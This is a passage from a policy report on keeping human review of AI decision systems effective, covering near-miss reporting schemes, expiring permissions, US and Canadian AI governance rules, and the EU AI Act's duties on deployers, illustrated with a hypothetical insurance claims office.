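| A reviewer sees the same misread clause for the third time in a week | Yes, one report for all three | Colleagues may be seeing it too |
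| A wrong denial reaches a customer, who loses money | Through the incident process | Harm has occurred, and the law may require a report |

Pooled reports can reveal a pattern that individual reviewers would miss, as the fifth row shows. In the earlier example of the misread flood clause, each reviewer's few corrections would look like ordinary work, but reports from ten people about the same clause would point to a common cause. Software that groups corrections by policy clause might find the pattern sooner. The VA's inspector general cites several studies in which computer monitoring found many times more possible adverse events than staff reports did. Staff reports are more useful for explaining why a person almost missed the error.

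A legal case from 2026 illustrates the role of luck. Submissions made for the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, cited two legal authorities that did not exist. The CPS said that generative AI may have produced them but that the main cause was inadequate checking. The false authorities passed from one document to another and got through an early stage of the case before someone noticed. The CPS then reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer. Apolitical's *Learning before harm* calls that review proportionate, but adds that a near-miss review should also check whether other lawyers still work the same way.

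If about ten events a week passed these thresholds, writing them up would take the claims office five hours. The thresholds are untested, so the office should check after three months whether they let too many events through. Near-miss reports will still leave out the errors that nobody notices, which increase as review drifts.

### Logs, vendors and lawyers

NASA can return the only record of who sent a report. But an office that uses AI usually logs who reviewed each case and when, so a report about a storm claim approved on a Tuesday evening may identify one person. The office can't simply delete the log, because it also shows what the AI produced. Police forces that use Axon's Draft One to write reports, for example, can choose to keep the original AI draft. Apolitical points out that without that draft, an error that was corrected can leave no trace in the finished document.

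Removing details makes a report safer for the reporter but less useful. *From model failure to system harm* recommends that a report on an AI incident in healthcare record the software version, the input, the output, what the user did and how often people used the system. The claims office could let an outside recipient hold those details under a case number and circulate only a summary with the month and type of claim. It could also record every search of the review log, so that a manager who tries to identify a reporter leaves a trace. Colleagues may still guess who the reporter is, so the promise not to punish an honest error has to hold even when everyone knows who made it.

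The vendor's contract may treat the system's outputs or test results as confidential, so the buyer should obtain the right to share reports, without customers' details, with regulators and other users. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) also advises hospitals to agree with vendors on a process for reporting and handling safety concerns.

Lawyers may object to writing anything down. In US civil cases, the other side can demand relevant documents through discovery, and a near-miss report could show that an insurer knew of a fault months before it harmed a customer. Congress responded to a similar objection from hospitals with a 2005 law that protects certain reports on medical errors. The Congressional Research Service's *Health Care Quality* describes the bill's aim as encouraging voluntary reporting. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider similar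 protection for reports about AI.

An insurer cannot assume that it has such protection and should take legal advice before it promises confidentiality. It can ask reporters to describe what happened without guessing who was to blame. But if it refuses to collect reports, the review logs will still contain evidence of the errors, and the fault will remain in place for the next customer.

### Schemes that collect AI near misses

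Healthcare has gone furthest with this kind of reporting. In 2025 the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. This guidance makes voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events one of its seven elements. It recommends that hospitals use their existing systems to record harm and near misses involving AI, then send reports with identities removed to an independent organization that can share the lessons. The guidance is voluntary, as is the certification programme that followed it, which 24x7 describes.

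Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has a working internal system for reporting AI near misses. Joyce and colleagues describe how it added an AI flag to its ordinary safety report form, so staff don't have to fill out a second one. When someone flags an event, a clinician who knows the AI system and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual review. They record the cause and classify the severity, with separate categories for harm, mitigated harm and near misses. Complaints about usability go into a separate list. The published description doesn't give the number of near misses or any evidence that errors fell.

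ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates faulty medical technology, now accepts reports of AI errors and near misses through a free, confidential channel that it has run since 1972. Its experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, which many hospital systems fail to do. ECRI has not said how many AI reports it has received. It surveyed 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety or risk. Of these, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading in the past year, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Another 35% were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output, and people who are unsure are unlikely to file a report.

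Pennsylvania's experience supports that concern. When the Patient Safety Authority (2025) searched a limited sample of its reports for AI, it found very few in which AI had caused or contributed to an event. More often, AI had helped detect a problem, such as a finding that a person had missed on a scan. The agency warned that staff may not know that a device uses AI, may not mention it, or may follow a bad recommendation that nobody recognizes as bad until much later. It asked reporters to write "AI" and the product's name in the description. A claims office can do this more easily because its software can attach the AI system's name and version to every report.

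Outside healthcare, most reporting schemes are new or focus on security. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI in July 2026 to let anyone report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). It is meant to send each report to every organization that needs it, but only a few had agreed to receive reports at launch. MITRE, a US research organization, runs an exchange where trusted contributors share protected information about AI incidents.

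In August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) asked for comments on a confidential exchange for AI security incidents. More than 120 organizations belong to the coalition behind it, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, Channel Dive reported. These deadlines suit a break-in better than a near miss in insurance review.

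In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who once reported his own mistake to NASA, compares the proposal with aviation. He supports it but notes that it has no neutral public body to play NASA's role and that governments could take part only as observers. He wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default. An insurer could ask its trade association to collect reports on those terms, but an association funded by insurers would be less independent of them than NASA is of the airlines.

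## Should permission to use an AI system expire?

Seeded errors, objections and near-miss reports can all show that a shortcut has become unsafe, but the shortcut stays in force until somebody acts on the evidence. In the claims office, a reviewer who wants to end the €500 rule has to notice the problem, collect evidence and persuade the manager to withdraw the rule, while the manager can keep it by doing nothing. With a sunset clause, the manager has to show why the rule should continue past its end date.

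The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, because whoever carries it loses if nobody can prove anything. Challenger's engineers had too little data on cold weather to prove that launching was unsafe. If the managers had needed to prove that it was safe, they would have lacked the data too, and the shuttle would have stayed on the ground. Likewise, an office that has never measured its catch rate can keep a permanent rule but would struggle to renew an expiring one.

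Expiry can also end a useful permission because nobody completed the renewal paperwork. It therefore works best where the organization can manage without the permission for a while.

### Dates, triggers and monitoring

An organization can reopen a decision to use AI in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody makes a new decision.

| Arrangement | What prompts a new decision | If nobody decides | Main weakness |
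| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard sunset | A date | The permission ends | The organization may depend too heavily on the system to let it end |
| Scheduled re-authorization | A date | The system usually keeps running | Reviews fall behind |
| Review after a change | A new model or a new use | The system keeps running, unless the change has to wait for approval | Someone has to notice the change and decide that it matters |
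| Continuous monitoring | A measurement that crosses a limit | The system keeps running | A problem that nobody measures triggers nothing |

Governments mostly use the last three for AI, although their rules contain a few hard deadlines.

### The US deadline for high-impact AI

The main US rule is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies. The memo's strictest requirements cover high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to benefits. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, a year after the memo's release, to document minimum practices for each high-impact use, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, human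 oversight and a way to appeal. They had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply.

The memo replaced a 2024 Biden administration memo that took a similar approach. Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*. The earlier memo required agencies to comply by December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year, so their time to comply started over when it was replaced.

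M-25-21 requires an agency to justify a system only once, to keep using it past the deadline. After that, the permission has no end date. Each impact assessment must include a schedule for reassessment, but the agency chooses the interval, and permission does not lapse if a reassessment is late. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are "of limited scale and duration", but the memo sets no maximum for either. The memo's only sunset clause applies to the council of agencies' chief AI officers, which closes after five years unless OMB's director extends it.

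The rules on waivers come closer to requiring expiry. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must personally certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must report a new waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. But the memo does not state that a waiver ends if the officer fails to certify it.

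### What agencies did at the deadline

In April 2026, FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies how they had complied (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Some agencies finished the work or stopped using systems, and others reclassified their systems.

| Agency | What it did or reported |
| --- | --- |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the required information for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
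| Labor | Paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement |
| NASA | Reported proper guardrails for its one high-impact use, although the independent review was unfinished |
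| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Published no update |

The deadline made agencies withdraw some systems, which a recommendation to review them might not have done. But the deadline doesn't apply if the agency decides that a system is not high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies had moved 32 of them out of the riskier category and eight into it. For over half of the 32, they reasoned that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision.

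That test is hard to apply to a system with human review. If a claims reviewer spends a minute on the summary and approves an AI-drafted refusal, the reviewer has formally made the decision, but the AI supplied nearly all of it. An agency could therefore exempt a system because a person reviews its output, even if that review has drifted. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Friedler, who worked on the Biden policy, suggested the easier test of whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. The article also reports 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then ruled were not.

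The high-impact category may be narrowing in practice. Under M-25-21, AI is presumed to be high-impact when it is a principal basis for hiring or pre-employment screening. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions are compatible if officials really weigh the applications themselves.

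The remaining systems were poorly documented. Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, and GovExec (2026) counted 215 of them at Veterans Affairs. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about risk controls. Agencies had been publishing these inventories since January, so some may have filled the gaps by April. Few systems needed a waiver to continue. FedScoop found one waiver in use, at an Energy Department laboratory, for a document-search tool that the department did not class as high-impact.

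Agencies had retired about 9% of the roughly 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventory. This figure can't show whether the rules ended them, because it includes any that agencies stopped for other reasons.

An expiry date also has no effect on an AI system that is missing from the organization's inventory. In March 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which uses AI to help select tax returns for audit, had an incomplete inventory. In September, the IRS's inspector general found inconsistent records of data-quality checks on the agency's high-impact models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) reported that the agency had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some.

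### Canada's review intervals

Canada has regulated its government's automated decisions since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to publish an impact assessment before it launches a system. The assessment assigns the system one of four impact levels. The version that followed the 2023 amendments required the head of the department to approve a level III system and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve a level IV system.

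These approvals come at the start and have no expiry date. Afterwards the department must review the assessment "on a scheduled basis", including when the system's functions or scope change, but the directive sets no interval. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* now states that departments must also approve each update. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed giving that approval to the assistant deputy minister responsible. This would make a specific person responsible for the decision, but that person's programme benefits from the system.

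The government did set a fixed interval for reviewing the directive itself, initially six months. Reevely (2022) reports in *Let us review the federal rules on AI less often, reviewers plead* that by July 2022 officials had not finished their third review, when they should have been on their sixth. They complained that their small team was always in "review mode" and that departments could not plan around rules that might change twice a year. Departments had published only five assessments, so there was little experience to learn from. In April 2023 the government lengthened the interval to two years and let its chief information officer order earlier reviews, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023).

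The longer interval was probably sensible, and someone with authority chose it openly. The delay was possible because missing a review had no consequence. If the directive had expired when a review was late, either officials would have finished sooner or Canada would have had no rules on automated decisions. That risk is a reason to put expiry dates on permissions and not on safeguards.

### From fixed terms to continuous security authorization

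US agencies have been renewing permission to run computer systems for much longer. Before a system goes into operation, a senior official reviews its security and accepts responsibility for the risk by signing an authorization to operate. For decades, OMB's policy required a new authorization at least every three years, or sooner after a significant change.

A security file can become outdated within weeks as attackers find new flaws and administrators change settings. Agencies spent heavily on documents that described a system as it stood on one day every three years. In September 2011 OMB told agencies to stop enforcing the static three-year cycle and instead use continuous monitoring to authorize systems on an ongoing basis. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the government's security standards, set out the method in its 2018 risk management framework. A system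 first needs an ordinary authorization and a working monitoring programme. The official then reviews current monitoring results at set intervals and after any serious event, such as a breach or a major change. In 2022 the Defense Department added its own conditions for continuous authorization, including active defence against attacks and control over where the software comes from.

The official still has to make decisions under this method, but with fresher evidence and no single expiry date. The method suits security because software can check every hour whether a server has the latest update, whereas it can't check whether a claims reviewer understood the file. The claims office could approximate this method with weekly seeded errors and blind decisions, if it agreed in advance what would happen when the catch rate fell below a limit. If an office without those measurements replaced its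 expiry date with "continuous monitoring", it would remove the only occasion when anyone had to check the system.

Security authorization does not establish that the risks of an AI use are acceptable, since a system can be secure against hackers and still deny benefits to eligible people. OMB treats security authorization and risk acceptance as separate decisions, so an agency needs both for a high-impact system.

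### What state sunset laws achieved

US states have tested expiry dates the longest. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, under which regulatory agencies would close on set dates unless the legislature renewed them. The campaign group Common Cause promoted the idea as a way to make agencies justify themselves. By 1981 about 35 other states had passed similar laws.

By 1990, when the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the states, about a dozen had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Reviews took legislators and their staff a lot of time and ended few sizable agencies. In Colorado's first round, the reviews cost far more than the small boards it abolished had been spending. The reviews also drew heavy lobbying. A board that licenses barbers matters a great deal to barbers and very little to anyone else, so nearly everyone who attended its hearing wanted to keep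 it.

Texas kept its 1977 sunset law and gave the reviews a permanent staff. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews each of about 130 agencies, usually every 12 years. By the early 2020s, the state had abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more. Far more often, the legislature renewed an agency and changed its powers or procedures. These counts can't show how many of those changes the legislature would have made anyway, but they suggest that sunset reviews are useful mostly for changing the terms of renewal. A similar review of an AI system would succeed if it led to a lower claim limit or a better summary, even if it never ended a contract.

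Texas also shows how an expiry date can be used as leverage. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, was due for renewal. Nobody had argued that Texas should stop licensing doctors, but the lieutenant governor would not let the renewal bill through without action on property taxes and on which public bathrooms transgender people could use. The legislature went home without passing the bill, and the governor had to call a special session to save the board.

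In a company, the vendor knows the renewal date and can arrive with a discount and a demonstration of the next version. Customers whose claims were wrongly refused do not know that a decision is due, so the challenger should bring their appeals to the meeting. To prevent last-minute bargaining, the office can set the conditions for renewal when it first grants permission.

### Does renewal become automatic?

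An expiry date often has no effect when letting permission lapse would hurt the people who have to decide. Congress puts end dates on the laws that authorize many federal programmes, then keeps funding the programmes after those dates pass. The Congressional Budget Office counted more than $500 billion of such spending in 2024. The people involved know that the date has no effect, so they don't prepare for it.

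A record of unbroken renewals is suspicious but doesn't prove that the reviews are a formality. Suppose an organization renews 20 AI permissions in a year and refuses none. If one in ten deserved refusal and the reviewers recognized every bad case, there would still be a 12% chance that all 20 were sound (0.9 to the power of 20). The conditions attached to renewals are more informative. If all 20 permissions are renewed with the same limits and no new tests, probably nobody examined them closely. The challenger could also submit a test application with an obvious flaw, such as a catch rate from the previous year, and see whether the person who signs it notices the flaw.

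### Updates that outrun the calendar

A yearly renewal can come too late if the vendor updates the system every month. By the renewal date, the office may have used 12 versions and be about to approve a thirteenth. Brookings notes that AI is developing so fast that a pilot may be obsolete before an agency can expand it.

Both governments therefore add a review after major changes. M-25-21 calls for reassessment after a "significant modification", meaning a change to the system or its use that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. In Canada, a significant modification leads to a new impact assessment, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. At the claims office, replacing the model or deciding to use it for injury claims would trigger a review.

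A rule that requires a new review only after a significant change could easily miss a series of small ones. If each monthly update raised the AI's error rate by 0.1 percentage points, no single update would look significant, but after a year the rate would have risen from 2.0% to 3.2%. The office should compare each new version with the one it last authorized, so that small changes can together trigger a review. An expiration date is still useful because the way people work can change gradually without any software update.

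### The renewal file

Suppose the claims office had approved the €500 rule in month 3 for only eight weeks and written down the conditions for renewal at the time. The head of claims would apply to renew it in month 5. The independent challenger would check the evidence and decide, subject as usual to the chief executive, and the file could fit on one page.

| Evidence | Condition set in month 3 | Result in month 5 |
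| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch rate on seeded errors in small claims | At least 60% | 20 of 100, so probably between 13% and 29% |
| AI error rate on small claims, from blind decisions | About 2%, as for other claims | 6 of 320, or 1.9% |
| Time saved | At least 150 hours a week | 200 hours a week |
| Changes to the system | A test before each update | One update, tested on the 300 settled claims |
| Objections and near misses | A written answer to each | Two near misses, both from exclusions missing in the summary |
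| Way back | Full review again within a week | Possible, because nobody has reassigned the hours |

Reviewing the 100 seeds using only the summaries would take under two hours, and the office already makes the blind decisions to measure the AI's error rate. The result is clear because someone wrote down the 60% figure beforehand. Without it, the head of claims could argue that 20% is acceptable for small sums.

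That argument has some merit. Returning to full review takes 200 hours a week and prevents 40 wrong decisions, or five hours per error. If an hour costs the office €35, preventing one error costs €175, which is less than the value of many of the claims but more than that of some. The challenger could refuse to renew the €500 rule and instead approve summary-only review below €100, with a new expiry date and a corrected summary. A wrong refusal of €90 may still matter a great deal to the customer, so the file should list wrong refusals separately from wrong payments.

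A full file for every AI tool would take a lot of staff time. If each file took one person a week, Veterans Affairs would need about two full-time staff to renew its 90 deployed high-impact uses each year. That seems reasonable for tools that help doctors read colonoscopies. For a tool that suggests meeting times, an entry in the inventory and a review after major changes should be enough. Spreading renewal dates over the year prevents a rush in which reviewers only skim each file.

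### Expiry day

Reviewers go back to opening the files if the €500 rule expires, but if permission for the whole AI system expires, the backlog grows by 8,000 claims a week, as it would in a long outage. The chief executive knows this and will renew the permission whatever the renewal file contains.

The office can make a refusal to renew believable by having the permission expire into a restricted mode that its staff can manage. Suppose 1,500 of the weekly drafts refuse claims. Reviewers could decide those claims from scratch, which would take 500 hours, and read only the summaries of the other 8,500, which would take about 142. That adds up to 642 hours, within the 667 that the office originally spent on review. Reviewers would catch only 20% of the errors in the 8,500 drafts, so about 136 wrong payments a week would go out, but no customer would receive a refusal drafted by the AI.

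Restricted mode needs its own end date, or it will become the normal way of working. Texas normally gives an abolished agency about a year to wind up its affairs. The claims office might allow 60 days. During that time, it could not use the AI for new kinds of claim, and the head of claims would have to fix the problem or arrange a replacement.

This plan also depends on staff still being available. In the original example, the office had moved so much staff time to its telephone lines by month 5 that restricted mode would require another 325 hours a week, or nearly ten people's weekly review time. The renewal file should name the people who would come back from the phones. The office should also run restricted mode for a day before each renewal decision, while the permission is still valid and a failure causes only a day's delay.

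## How far do the EU AI Act's duties on deployers counter drift?

The EU AI Act places several legal duties on deployers of high-risk AI systems. A chief executive cannot postpone these duties the way they could postpone an internal expiry date. The duties address much of what went wrong in the claims office, such as changes whose combined effect nobody assessed. However, the Act does not require deployers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, and most of the duties do not apply yet.

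### When the duties start

The Act became law in 2024, and most of its rules on high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline.

| Date | What applies to deployers |
| --- | --- |
| February 2, 2025 | The AI literacy duty, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
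| December 2, 2027 | The main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications |
| August 2, 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots |
| August 2, 2030 | A final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Since no deployer has had to comply with the main duties, there are no inspections or fines by which to judge them.

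Older systems may stay exempt from the rules for much longer. If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. A company that buys a CV-sorting system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet any of the main duties. A series of small updates might never bring the system under the rules.

### What counts as high-risk

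An AI system is generally high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for employers as an example. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

The claims office's system probably falls outside both groups. For insurers, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, while the office decides claims for storm damage and burst pipes. The office has to comply with the AI literacy duty and data-protection law, but not with the high-risk rules. Those rules would apply to a public authority that used the same software to decide who gets welfare benefits. Suppose a public benefits office has the same 20 reviewers, 10,000 drafts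 a week and six months of shortcuts as the claims office.

The benefits office could not avoid the rules by arguing that people review the system's output, as a US agency might. The law firm Arthur Cox says that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose.

A provider can still declare an Annex III system not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that this exception is narrow under the draft guidelines and never covers systems that profile people. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but legislators kept it after data-protection authorities objected.

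A deployer's use of an AI system can also drift into the high-risk category. Suppose a personnel department uses a general-purpose chatbot to tidy up notes on job applicants, then to summarize applications, and finally to rank them. By the last step, the department may have given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. Article 25 would then treat the employer as the provider, whose duties are much heavier. This gives deployers a strong reason to track how staff use a tool, but it has no effect if nobody notices that staff have started using the chatbot to rank applications.

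### The duties one by one

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended text of Articles 26 and 27, which contain most of the deployer's duties. The last column lists evidence an inspector could reasonably ask for, although the Act does not list what inspectors should examine.

| Duty | Drift it could slow | Evidence to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the provider's instructions | Shortcuts that become routine | The instructions, the office's current procedure and a sample of files |
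| Assign competent, trained and supported overseers with authority | Loss of skill and pressure for speed | Training records, minutes per file, and cases where a reviewer overruled the system |
| Keep the input data it controls relevant and representative | Use on cases the system does not suit | The mix of recent cases, compared with the intended use |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk | Missing feedback | Monitoring results and what managers did about them |
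| Keep logs for at least six months | Loss of the record of earlier practice | Logs from before and after each change in procedure |
| Inform affected workers and their representatives | Changes that only managers know about | The notice and its date |
| Tell people that the system is used in decisions about them | Wrong decisions that nobody disputes | Letters to applicants |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Small changes that nobody adds up | The assessment and every update |
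| Explain a decision on request | Approval without reading the file | Explanations, checked against the files |
| Support AI literacy | Ignorance of the system's usual mistakes | Training material and attendance records |

The duty to follow the provider's instructions could stop a shortcut most directly. If the instructions require reviewers to open the file before every refusal, the benefits office would break the law in month 3 by letting them read only the summary. If the instructions only recommend "appropriate human review", the office probably would not break the law. A provider that sells its system as a way to save labour has little reason to require reviewers to spend four minutes on each file.

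The duty to assign competent overseers also doesn't set a minimum time for review. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. By month 5 the benefits office would spend 317 hours on 10,000 drafts, or 1.9 minutes each, down from 4 minutes at the start. An inspector could argue that a reviewer with one minute per file lacks the "necessary support" that the Act requires. The office could answer that trained staff with full authority had approved every file.

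The input-data duty would matter if the benefits office started to scan handwritten forms into a system designed for typed ones. The 2026 amendments also let deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions to look for bias, but do not require them to look for it.

### Monitoring, suspension and logs

The monitoring duty concerns the AI system rather than its reviewers. A deployer that monitored the system properly should notice if its error rate doubled. But if the reviewers went from catching 70% of the AI's errors to catching 20%, the monitoring data might show nothing wrong, because the system itself would be working as before.

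A deployer must suspend the system, and inform the provider and the authority, if it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act does not set an error rate that triggers this duty. A benefits office that plants errors as a test may find that it has to suspend its system, leaving 8,000 claims undecided each week. An office that measures nothing can more easily say that it had no reason for concern. Inspectors could reduce this incentive to avoid measurement by treating the lack of any measurement as a failure to monitor.

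A financial institution, such as a bank or insurer, automatically fulfils the monitoring duty if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. Whether anyone monitors a bank's AI system for scoring loan applicants therefore depends on how well those older rules cover it.

The benefits office could also lawfully delete its month 1 logs by the end of month 7, even though they might be the only evidence that reviewers once opened every file. The Act requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", of at least six months, so an inspector could ask for a longer one. To measure drift, the office would need to keep at least a sample of the early logs for as long as it used the system.

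### Telling people, and explaining decisions

An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system that those workers will be subject to. For example, it would have to tell warehouse workers before using an AI system to assign their shifts. The duty does not clearly cover the benefits office's reviewers, because the system assesses claimants. The reviewers would have a stronger claim to be informed if the software also ranked them by speed. Even if the duty covered them, it would entitle them to information about the system but give them no right to object to a shortcut.

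The duty to inform claimants may do more to counter drift, because people who know that an AI system was involved may be more willing to dispute a refusal. Article 86 adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most Annex III uses when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

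Suppose the benefits office refuses 1,500 claims a week and one person in a hundred asks why. The office would have to explain 15 decisions, which would take five hours a week at 20 minutes each. A reviewer who had read only the summary would need to read the file, and might find that the refusal was wrong. These 15 claims would not be a random sample, because people who cannot read the letter or who expect to lose seldom ask. The office should still record how many explanations uncover an error.

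### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

Article 27 applies to public bodies, to private organizations that provide public services, and to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess and price life and health insurance. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure. Before first using a high-risk system, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
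- how long and how often it will use it
- who is likely to be affected, and how they could be harmed
- how people will oversee it
- what the organization will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer sends the results to the authority that supervises AI systems in its country, and must update the assessment if it considers that any of these elements has changed.

In month 3, the benefits office would have to change its description of human oversight from "a reviewer checks every draft against the file" to something like "a reviewer reads the summary for smaller claims". Whoever wrote this would have to compare the new practice with the original one instead of with last month's. The month 6 rewrite of the procedure would prompt another update, so if the office obeyed the rule, it would have a written record of its drift.

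But the office decides whether anything has changed, so an office that has stopped noticing its shortcuts will not update its assessment. Article 27 sets no review date and does not expressly require the office to send updates to the authority.

In November 2026 the Commission asked for comments on a draft template for the assessment (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The consultation runs until January 15, 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version. Respondents could propose adding a catch rate to the section on human oversight, so that a deployer without one would at least have to say so.

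### AI literacy

Since July 2026, an amended Article 4 has required deployers to take measures that support the AI literacy of the people who use AI systems on their behalf. Previously, deployers had to ensure literacy as far as they could. Under the new text, they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy for any individual. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on organizations, particularly smaller businesses.

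The duty covers AI systems of every risk level, so the claims office already has to comply. Paul Weiss advises companies to document their measures and keep training records. These records could show an inspector that reviewers had learned about the AI's usual mistakes. But they would be poor evidence that reviewers catch those mistakes, since the 2010 review of automation bias found that training did not prevent the bias.

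### Serious incidents

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of several harms, including death, serious damage to someone's health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Under *Article 73*, the provider must normally report the incident within 15 days. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the deployer instead.

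If a colleague stops a wrongful refusal before it reaches a claimant, no such harm has occurred, so the incident rule does not apply. The event might still reveal a risk serious enough for the office to suspend the system. If it does not, it belongs in voluntary near-miss reporting.

The EU did not postpone the articles on incident reports and explanations. Incident reports start on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and the same general date applies to explanations. However, both articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, so the articles probably have little practical effect before then.

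### How Article 14 divides oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, this requirement starts on the same dates as the deployer's main duties. Some oversight measures, such as a stop button, are built into the product. The provider can specify others for the deployer to carry out, such as a second check of every refusal, and the deployer then has to supply the people and time for them.

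The provider must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Laws rarely name a psychological tendency. It is hard to say what would count as complying with the last requirement, because a warning on the screen might make a reviewer aware of automation bias without making them open the file.

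Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on the provider. Automation bias also depends on task design and working conditions, and the deployer controls much of both. A provider cannot, for example, reduce the benefits office's backlog. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should draw on research into automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

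The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, two competent people must each verify it separately, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work. An inspector can at least check whether the two people recorded their own judgements before either saw the other's, but most deployers are not subject to a comparable rule.

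### Four practices the Act does not require

No article requires deployers to measure what share of the AI's errors their reviewers catch. Article 15 covers the accuracy of the AI system, which the provider has to state in the instructions. A deployer could therefore know that the AI is wrong in 2% of cases without knowing how many of those errors its staff catch. Tests with seeded errors would be the most direct evidence of competent oversight, but the Act doesn't explicitly require them.

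The Act does not require staff to practise working without the AI either. Under Article 14, an overseer must be able to disregard the system's output or stop the system, but this does not ensure that anyone can decide a claim without it.

Staff who believe their employer has broken the Act can complain to the national authority, and EU whistleblower rules protect them when they report a breach. A reviewer who thinks a shortcut is lawful but unwise has no such route. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a provision that lets national laws and collective agreements protect workers further. A union could use this provision to negotiate a channel for dissent.

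Permission to use a high-risk system generally has no expiry date. The Article 27 assessment describes a period of use, but the deployer may continue using the system after that period ends. The Act does set end dates elsewhere. When an outside body certifies a system, the provider's certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and renewal requires a new assessment. Tests of high-risk systems in real conditions can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more.

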